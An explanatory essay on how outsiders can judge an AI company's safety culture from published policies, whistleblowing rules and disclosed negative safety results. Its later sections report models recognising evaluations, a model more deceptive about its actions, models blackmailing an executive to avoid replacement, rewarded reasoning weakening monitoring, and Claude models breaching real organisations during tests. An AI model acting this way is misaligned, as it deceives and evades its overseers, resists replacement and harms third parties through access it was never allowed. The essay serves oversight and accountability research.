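# Judging an AI company's safety culture from what it publishes: bad safety results, whistleblowing and dissent

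## What safety culture is and why outsiders must infer it

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation acts when safety conflicts with speed or profit. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and aviation, medicine and chemical engineering have since adopted it. More recently, people have applied it to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders cannot sit in the meetings where such a company decides whether to delay a model or act on an employee's warning, so they have to infer its safety culture from what it publishes and what leaks.

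### Origin and definition

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, an expert panel called the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group reviewed the accident for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its summary report that year introduced the phrase "safety culture". The phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), written by the same group, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear plant safety issues get the attention "warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, available in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), drops the restriction to nuclear plants.

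The word "overriding" is central to the definition. Every operator values safety when it doesn't conflict with other goals, so the group asked for a policy statement making plain that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. The group also recognized that attitudes are hard to observe, but it argued that they lead to tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes themselves. At a power plant, these signs include the number and severity of significant events, the backlog of work orders and the time that safety systems spend out of service. An assessor can also ask staff at various levels, for example, whether they follow procedures when a quicker method is available.

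The group went into such detail because it expected every operator to respond to its general principles with "But this is what we do already". But it offered its questions as an aid to self-examination and did not want them used as a yes/no checklist. It thought good practices were not enough if people carried them out mechanically.

The guidance says managers should treat mistakes mainly as something to learn from and encourage staff to report their own. Managers may still discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failings, but never in a way that leads others to hide errors.

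The British psychologist James Reason developed this idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In Reason's account, a safe organisation is first of all an informed one, whose managers know its current hazards. Serious accidents are rare, so most of that knowledge has to come from staff who report slips and near misses, and staff have little reason to report anything that will earn them a reprimand. A reporting culture therefore depends on what Reason called a just culture, in which people trust that honest mistakes will go unpunished and know what counts as recklessness, which can still be punished. Reason drew several practical conditions for reporting from aviation's schemes: confidentiality, protection from discipline as far as practicable, keeping the people who collect reports separate from those who can punish, quick feedback, and an easy way to file.

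### How bad news got lost at NASA

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died. People at NASA had raised serious concerns within a day of the launch, according to *Self evaluation tool*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE).

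Shuttles struck by foam on earlier flights had returned safely, and managers had come to see the strikes as an acceptable abnormality. The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault* links that attitude to the managers' lack of interest in obtaining spy satellite photographs of Columbia. Without photographs, the engineers could not show how bad the damage was. The investigators found much the same sequence in the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes them as saying that both cases involved "concerns not voiced, information overlooked or dropped from briefings".

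The most useful finding for outsiders in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* is that NASA's description of its own safety culture "did not reflect reality". NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". In fact, shuttle safety staff had failed to assess anomalies adequately and had often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision. An outsider who had heard only NASA's briefing would have rated its safety culture highly.

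In a passage from nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein advises investigators to look for conflicts between the values an organisation professes and how it actually behaves, and then to find out what drives the behaviour. This requires evidence of both, and professed values are far easier to find than evidence of behaviour.

NASA's history is also a reason for caution about reforms that follow a scandal. The agency changed its practices after the Challenger accident, but the board that investigated the Columbia accident found that by the eve of that accident the old practices "had returned", including schedule pressure and "a silent safety program" (quoted by the Center for Public Integrity). The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told PBS that the shuttle programme had reorganised over the years in ways that emphasised cost and schedule.

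### The companies and their documents

Only a few companies build frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and others in China, have built competing models.

Three kinds of company document matter most for judging them:

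- A safety framework sets out a company's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.
- A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the company's tests of it and the problems they found.
- A risk report is the company's argument about how much danger its models pose, and why.

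Companies write all of these themselves. Outside evaluators, which test models or review safety claims, provide a partial check. They include METR, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Why the problem is sharper at AI companies

Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. A dangerous AI model may give outsiders no such signal. Its developer may discover during training or internal testing that it can help with a cyberattack, or that it deceives its testers, well before the public can use it. The evidence is then in logs and test results on the company's own computers. Nuclear plants also answer to a regulator, and the IAEA guidance assumes that the regulator has local representatives who deal openly with the plant's management.

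In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that AI had nothing comparable. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024). They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. The law gave limited help to a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger within the company, to an authority or to the public. Ordinary protections centre on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers broke no law. Some signers also feared retaliation, meaning any harm done to a person for raising a concern, from dismissal to quiet exclusion. Six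 signed anonymously.

Money adds to the pressure. The IAEA group warned against rewarding plant staff for output alone. Many employees of AI companies hold equity, often worth a great deal, and its value rises with the company's commercial success, so a warning that delays a product can cost the person who gives it and their colleagues money. Staff can usually sell shares in a private company only when the company permits it, which gives the employer leverage over them even after they leave. Some departing employees also sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company.

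The pressure probably varies between firms. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), which launched a scorecard rating AI companies on safety, a commenter called Linch observed that Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Most of the variation in their earnings would therefore not come from AI, at least in the short term. Linch also noted that the scorecard ranked OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies on their activities, though their incentives looked to Linch "really bad for safety". Linch was confused about how much good conduct today should count against a motive to behave worse later. Incentives alone cannot settle this, because a company can be under pressure without giving way to it.

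Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the scorecard, sent questions directly to several of the companies and received almost no answers (*Questions for labs*, 2024). One person replied, in a personal capacity and to a very limited extent. Employees may not know the whole picture either. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman argued that companies have an incentive to mislead in their internal communications as well as their public ones. If he is right, testimony from insiders also needs checking, although an incentive to mislead does not prove that a given company does so.

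### The exchange of spring 2024

AI Lab Watch went online on 30 April 2024. A commenter on its launch post on the forum LessWrong suggested adding a row for "Transparency". The row would cover whether a company encourages or discourages whistleblowing, whether it reports bad news about safety or only new ideas and positive results, and whether the public gets enough information to judge its safety culture and governance.

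In the reply, the commenter asked what a company could publish to demonstrate an adequate safety culture, using criteria that an assessor could evaluate objectively, with as few opaque judgement calls as possible. The commenter had no worked-out answer and wondered whether AI governance specialists had written one. The table lists the seven proposals brainstormed in the thread alongside their nearest equivalents in the 1991 nuclear guidance.

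| Proposal in the thread | Nearest equivalent in the IAEA guidance |
|---|---|
| Run anonymous surveys of employees' attitudes to safety and publish the results | Conversations with staff at various levels about their attitudes |
| Encourage executives, employees, board members and advisers to blog regularly about governance and safety culture, including their disagreements over important policies | Willingness to be open in safety matters |
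| Officially encourage internal and external whistleblowers, for example with money, and publish the policies | Tangible rewards for commendable attitudes to safety |
| Make public safety commitments and report regularly on them, for example on how much computing power each safety team receives and uses | Adequate staff, funding and equipment for safety |
| Promise publicly to report negative safety news | Reporting of errors, even those without apparent consequences |
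| Publish important governance documents | A safety policy statement and written definitions of responsibility |
| Build a record of making and keeping non-trivial commitments of any kind | Timely corrective action after significant events |

The equivalents are loose, because the nuclear guidance mostly describes what managers and inspectors should see inside a plant, while the thread asked companies to show outsiders the same sort of evidence. External whistleblowing is paired with a nuclear item about rewards from one's own managers, which is not a real counterpart.

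A company's promise to report negative safety results also helps employees report concealment. Such a result may be a method that failed, an unfavourable finding about the company's model, or a breakdown in its procedures. Concealing one may break no law, which leaves a worried employee in the position the open letter described. If the company has publicly promised to disclose these results, a manager who conceals one has broken a specific promise, which the employee can report. The commenter proposed the commitment partly for this reason.

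A published whistleblowing policy, by contrast, is little evidence of whether the channel works. To judge that, outsiders need outcome figures: how many reports staff made, what came of them, how many people complained of retaliation, and how satisfied the whistleblowers were. None of the seven proposals includes a request for these figures.

A disagreement elsewhere in the launch discussion shows why regular reports on resources would help. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, for use over four years. Dan H, a commenter, considered this a huge commitment and had heard OpenAI employees complain that the team had too much. Stein-Perlman, relying on the public wording of the promise, thought the guaranteed minimum might be quite small by 2027 because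 the company's total computing power was growing exponentially. If OpenAI had published how much the team actually received, both could have based their arguments on that figure.

The request for objective criteria is harder to meet. It calls for something close to the checklist that the nuclear experts had declined to supply, with tests that two people using the same public evidence would mark the same way. Such tests can miss things that informed people already believe. Dan H thought Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. Dan H pointed to one concrete practice, the physical security keys that Google's staff use to log in, and was unsure what else a good checklist would contain.

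## Turning a vague virtue into a test anyone can apply

A test that strangers would mark alike is a checkable criterion. "The company has a strong safety culture" is not one, because two well-informed people can read the same documents and disagree. Whoever writes a checkable criterion has to settle four things in advance:

- the evidence that counts, such as policies on the company's website or court records
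- the form of the answer, either yes/no or a number
- the date on which the answer has to be true
- the mark to give when the assessor finds no information.

Assessors can easily forget to record the date they checked. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes it as the first major AI company to do so. Two assessors who looked for that policy a month apart that autumn could have given opposite answers and both been right.

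Numbers also need a stated base, which was the point of Stein-Perlman's doubts about OpenAI's 20% computing pledge.

### A worked example

The question of whether a company supports whistleblowers covers its formal rules, how its managers behave, and whether staff trust either. The table replaces it with six narrower tests, which the assessor answers as of 1 December 2026. The assessor answers the first four from the policy on the company's website, and answers no if there is no policy. If the assessor finds no figures for the fifth, the answer is "not disclosed", because a zero would mean that nobody had reported anything. For the sixth, the assessor searches public court records and writes down the number found, even if it is zero.

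| Test | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Can anyone read the full whistleblowing policy on the company's website? | Whether staff know about the policy or trust it |
| Does the policy name a recipient for reports outside the reporter's own chain of managers? | Whether the recipient is independent in practice and can change anything |
| Does it forbid retaliation over safety concerns that involve no breach of the law? | Whether managers obey it, especially when retaliation takes a quiet form |
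| Does it allow staff to contact a regulator without telling the company first? | Whether a regulator would act, and whether staff would dare |
| How many reports and how many retaliation complaints did the company disclose for 2025? | The reason for the number: few reports may mean few problems or frightened staff |
| How many people have alleged in court since 1 December 2024 that the company retaliated against them over a safety concern? | Whether the allegations are true, and everyone who settled or kept quiet |

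A good lawyer could get a company through the first four tests in a few days. OpenAI published its policy after a damaging public row, and Transformer wondered how much of it was public relations. The four tests can't settle that, because a sincere company would get the same marks as an embarrassed one. The last two tests are closer to measuring conduct, but even with a correct count of the cases, an assessor may not know whether a higher number is good or bad.

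### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the 16 companies had kept them.

The researchers first split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, keeping the original wording. For example, a commitment to research on societal risks became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. They then wrote more specific criteria for each indicator. To pass on internal red-teaming, in which staff attack their own model to find its weaknesses, a company had to show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and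 national security. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises but failed because the researchers found no evidence that the exercises covered those areas.

The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because they thought it fairer for companies to control their own scores. They reviewed hundreds of documents and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find some of them. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

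Two of the researchers independently marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for each mark. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call 76% substantial agreement, which seems a little generous because just over half of the final marks were passes, so two people marking at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. But the team refined its criteria in response to the disagreements, so two new people using the final criteria might do better than 76%. The team also published the reason for every mark, so readers can dispute any of them.

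| Company | Passes out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average was 53%. The figures above come from the study's score tables and are consistent with its reported averages, but its text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each.

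The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. The scoring accounts for some of that gap, because forum membership could itself earn a company two of the 30 marks, both for sharing information. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, 69% against 45%. The researchers suspect this is because the early signatories' practices fitted the commitments better. Another possible explanation is that the largest companies employ more people to write public documents.

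| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

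Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The study gives two averages for the security of weights because it treats Palantir in two ways.

A company could pass even if some of its conduct worked against the commitment. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment was so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. They did reject some of the companies' claims, however. Meta considered that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was already public.

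The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. It also gives every indicator equal weight, so an educational programme for workers counts as much as a programme to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, fit each company's role, and require public progress reports. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken, but don't treat it as proof that those actions were sufficient.

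### What the easy tests miss

The indicator closest to safety culture was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. A company passed if it identified such a team and published something showing that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Their documents described safety assessments before launch and teams with the power to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, failed.

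The marks show which companies had publicly described a team's powers, so they don't establish that Inflection had a better safety culture than Anthropic. An assessor would learn more from whether the team had ever delayed a profitable launch and what happened to its members afterwards, but companies rarely publish that.

The main trade-off in writing criteria is between evidence that is easy to check and evidence that matters more. Documents are easy to check, but a company can produce them cheaply when it is under no pressure. Behaviour under pressure matters more, but it is uncommon and mostly happens in private. An assessor can look for moments of pressure that leave a public trace, such as a delayed release or a promise that fell due while a competitor was ahead. Each company may have only one or two of these a year, so a single ambiguous case can change the verdict.

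### Signals that cost something

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. Employers can't directly see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has reason to claim to be excellent. Michael Spence showed how better-informed people in such markets can convey what they know. His main example, according to the Nobel Prize's page *A. Michael Spence*, was education as a signal of productivity. A degree can signal productivity even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to get.

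The same reasoning applies to disclosures. Let *B* be what a company gains when people believe it is careful, for example in recruits, customers and gentler regulation. A disclosure separates careful companies from careless ones when:

cost to a careful company < *B* < cost to a careless company

If the harm from publishing is below *B* for both, both will publish and outsiders will learn nothing. A whistleblowing policy is probably close to this case. An honest staff survey is different because publishing it does little harm where staff trust their managers but can be very embarrassing where they don't.

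In practice, what a company publishes only partly separates careful companies from careless ones, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an assessor initially gives a company a 50% chance of being careful. If 90% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones publish a whistleblowing policy, finding one raises the estimate only to 53%. If 60% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones publish full outcome figures, finding those raises it to 86%. The policy is still worth looking for, because its absence lowers the estimate to 33%. Documents that are easy to publish are therefore more useful for spotting careless companies than for identifying careful ones.

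CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied costly signals to AI in October 2023 and described four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment, which costs the sender its reputation if it backs down.
- **Sunk costs:** paying from the start, for example by building facilities to test models.
- **Installment costs:** taking on a continuing expense, such as regular verification of AI systems.
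- **Reducible costs:** paying at first but recovering some of the money later, depending on what the sender does, as with investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

Spending a lot on safety doesn't by itself distinguish a careful company from a careless one, since a rich and careless company can afford a testing facility too. A commitment that limits what a company can do later works only if somebody notices when the company breaks it and the company suffers as a result.

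Withholding a product costs a company more than most disclosures do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. A company interested only in revenue would have been reluctant to give up the public sales. But the announcement also advertised how powerful the model was, and that publicity may have made up for some of the lost revenue. Withholding the model is still better evidence of a safety culture than a promise to withhold dangerous models someday.

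The seven proposals from the 2024 AI Lab Watch discussion differ a good deal on both counts. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Proposal | Can a stranger check it? | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish governance documents | Yes | Low: the company can publish them and ignore them |
| Promise to report bad safety news | The promise, yes; whether the company keeps it, rarely | Low at first, higher if staff can report a breach |
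| Encourage and reward whistleblowers | The policy, yes; actual payments, usually not | Low for a policy, higher if the company really pays |
| Let staff and leaders blog about disagreements | The posts, yes; whether the disagreements are serious, only by judgement | Moderate: the company can permit mild criticism only |
| Publish anonymous staff surveys | Publication, yes; accuracy, only if an outsider runs the survey | Moderate: it can choose soft questions, but staff may contradict the results |
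| Report the resources of safety teams | Yes, if the company defines its units | Moderate to high: many employees would know that a figure was false, though relabelling other work as safety is easier |
| Build a record of keeping serious promises | Yes, if each promise had a date and a measure | High: it takes years, unless the promises were easy |

### When the assessor finds nothing

Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 on an indicator if they found nothing relevant or if what they found fell short. They justify this on the grounds that the commitments were prominent and public, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept the other seven and still scored badly.

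Adobe's score depends heavily on this rule. Adobe passed 11 of the 30 indicators, which gave it a published score of 37%. On nine others the researchers found something relevant but judged it insufficient, and on the remaining ten they found nothing relevant. If Adobe met all ten of those indicators without saying so, it deserved 70%. Dropping those ten from the calculation would give 55%.

Dropping the gaps rewards secrecy, because a company that published one flattering fact and nothing else would score 100%. Counting silence as failure gives companies a reason to publish, and it favours those that follow AI Lab Watch's advice to announce good actions and, where relevant, demonstrate them. But readers may take a low score as proof of bad practice. An assessor can avoid much of this confusion by recording "no evidence" separately from "fail" and publishing the range, which for Adobe would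 be 37% to 70%.

How much to infer from a company's silence depends on why it might be silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong and can prove it to an attacker. When the defender is strong, the system always provides the proof and the attacker stays away. The attacker therefore treats silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack. This inference works because the attacker knows that the system has the information and would always reveal good news.

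AI companies sometimes have other reasons to keep quiet. Details of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. But at least one company passed each of the three indicators on weight security, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably say more without harm.

Questions that don't apply to a company are better left out of its total. The study instead counted them as passes, so Anthropic, which made no models that generate audio or images, received all four marks for labelling such content. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, received those four and, in the score tables, three more for weight security, because the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models. Half of its 14 passes therefore came from questions that did not apply to it, and it scored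 30% on the remaining 23 indicators. Elsewhere the study counts Palantir as having failed on weight security, so the average for that commitment is 23% in one place and 17% in another.

Another remedy is to ask the company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on what they disclose. Seven companies prepared their own reports, the index's team wrote six more, and all 13 companies could respond to their initial scores before the team settled the final ones. If a company has had the chance to fill a gap and hasn't, it is more likely to be withholding something. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, compared with 53% in the White House study. The two studies covered different periods and asked different questions, but a reader's impression of IBM would depend heavily on which one they saw.

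### Once companies know the test

A company that knows the test can work on passing it instead of on the conduct it is meant to measure. *Safety culture for AI is important*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people don't care about safety, and cites car companies that cheated on emissions tests. Where people do care, it argues, audits and standards can help them act on it. But both kinds of company may tick the same boxes, which would make it hard for an outsider to tell them apart.

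A company can game an indicator without lying. All 16 companies in the White House study passed the indicator on joining a forum for safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Joining was enough, so the indicator could not distinguish between them. Salesforce might have gained a mark for red-teaming by publishing a sentence about which risks its existing exercises covered, which would have been useful to readers but would not have made any model safer. A company can also lower its count of whistleblower reports by making reporting unpleasant, or raise it by including routine complaints.

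The criteria are checkable so that strangers can repeat the assessment and compare one year with the next. Keeping the criteria secret or changing them every year would make it harder for companies to prepare, but it would also prevent this.

A test is better if the easiest way to pass it is to do the thing it measures. A company can't easily fake delivering a specific report by a specific date, although it can choose promises that are easy to keep. Court records are also fairly reliable evidence because the company doesn't control them, and so are an outside evaluator's findings if the company can't block their publication. The company may still influence this evidence by settling a lawsuit or choosing a friendly evaluator. An assessor can make that harder by recording who chose the evaluator, who paid, and whether the company could block publication.

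## Whether a company publishes its own bad safety results

Bad news that a company publishes when it could have kept quiet is some of the best evidence outsiders have about its priorities. But negative safety results can concern methods, models or procedures, and some are harder to admit than others. Admitting that a method failed mostly hurts researchers' pride, while an unfavourable finding about a model can stop a product launch. An assessor who only counts admissions will give too much credit for the easy ones.

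### Methods that failed

By early 2025 many researchers had spent years working on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the activity inside an AI model as a combination of a few "features". Researchers hope each feature matches a concept a person would recognise. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether the features were useful for detecting when users ask for something harmful, even if they disguise the request.

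The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different disguises. For comparison, it used a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of harmful from harmless prompts, the probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors built on the autoencoders' features did worse. The team had predicted that detectors combining a few features would handle unfamiliar prompts better than the probe, but they handled them worse. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations improved the results, but the probe still did better. The team did use the features to find a flaw in the data: only the harmless examples contained questions. It decided to move most of its effort elsewhere.

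Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed the interpretation, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe on this task, so the result was evidence about interpretability in general more than about autoencoders. DeepMind's researchers replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for their decision. They had published enough detail for a rival's employee to argue with them, which is a good sign in itself. Later work also supported their pessimism. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

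The disclosure did DeepMind little harm. It made a set of autoencoders the company had already released look less valuable, but it did not make any product look dangerous. The forum that hosted the post featured it prominently, partly because it reported negative results. Such posts were still rare. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues remarked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether sparse autoencoders helped with practical tasks. Many people were working on them, so some failures probably went unpublished.

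Anthropic has published a failure closer to its commercial product. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reported that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its behaviour on that test, but not in separate automated audits. The paper called this kind of training risky because it hides misbehaviour from the test without removing much of it. Other training did carry over, including training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, wrote more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic sells Claude partly on its good character, so this admission gives customers and regulators a reason for doubt that the autoencoder results did not.

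### Unfavourable findings about a company's own models

Companies usually publish bad safety results in system cards. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour in 2025, the model scored 0%, the best possible result. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then found that the model had recognised it was being tested, as DeepMind's Neel Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic published this finding even though it made the score less reassuring.

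The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, contained more awkward results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could no longer use its formal tests to rule out that the model had reached the next danger level for automating AI research, and relied on a survey of its own employees instead. The model had also reached the ceiling of the company's hacking tests, so those tests could not measure how capable it was. Mowshowitz was alarmed but thought every other company's system was worse. In a milder example, Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the danger level itself. Both companies released their models anyway, so the findings caused some embarrassment but no known loss of sales.

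In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and used outside tools without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding product. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the news came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model.

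That is strong evidence, but a less careful company might have cancelled the release too. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it did not lose its whole investment. It was also under heavy pressure after a summer of incidents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside checks.

Comparisons with competitors are another useful test, because a company has an obvious reason to withhold those it loses. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), said that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. It also reported worse results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which made it easier for Anthropic to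 publish.

Some bad results help the company that publishes them. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, models in a fictional office tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The finding may be sound. But Anthropic wanted policymakers to take misalignment seriously, so its decision to publish is weak evidence of what it would do with a result that hurt its case.

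The people who write a frank system card may still be unhappy with the company. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought the company's culture was not careful enough. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

### Failures of a company's own procedures

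Outsiders have almost no way to discover a mistake in training, so a company that admits one has usually chosen to. In May 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally rewarded models' written reasoning in some training runs, against its own policy. Its reasoning models write out this reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check it for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write whatever looks good, making misbehaviour harder to detect. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a summary of the company's announcement, lists several affected models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, fixed the fault, and asked three outside groups to review its analysis.

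Anthropic made its largest admission after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Hamit (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake involving an outside testing company, Irregular, had left a connection open. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the system was probably real but continued the attack.

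Anthropic found the three cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. But its main competitor had just admitted something similar, which made Anthropic's own admission less damaging than it would have been a month earlier.

Anthropic reported the facts of the incidents before it accepted what they meant. It first described them as closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's list that includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration was the best explanation, a position it later backed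 away from. The July account had already reported that Claude carried on after realising its target was probably real, so readers could question the first diagnosis a month before Anthropic revised it. An assessor should therefore give more weight to a company's detailed account of events than to its verdict on them.

Anthropic also paused its cybersecurity tests and moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It paused some training too, although it had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most of this disruption came from fixing the problem, so a secretive company that fixed it properly would have faced it too. The table is meant to separate out what Anthropic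 lost by going public.

| Disclosure | What publication cost | Why an assessor might discount it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method | Some prestige for its earlier research | No product looked less safe |
| Anthropic: training on test-like cases does not carry over | Some trust in how it trains Claude | It also reported methods that worked better |
| Anthropic: Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests | A perfect safety score | It had already decided to release the model |
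| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra too deceptive to release | Embarrassment just before its conference, on top of the lost launch | It was under legal and public pressure |
| OpenAI: accidental grading of models' reasoning | A documented breach of its own policy | It reported no clear harm |
| Anthropic: Claude broke into three organisations | Public proof of weak containment | OpenAI had made a similar admission nine days before |

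### Bad news that companies held back

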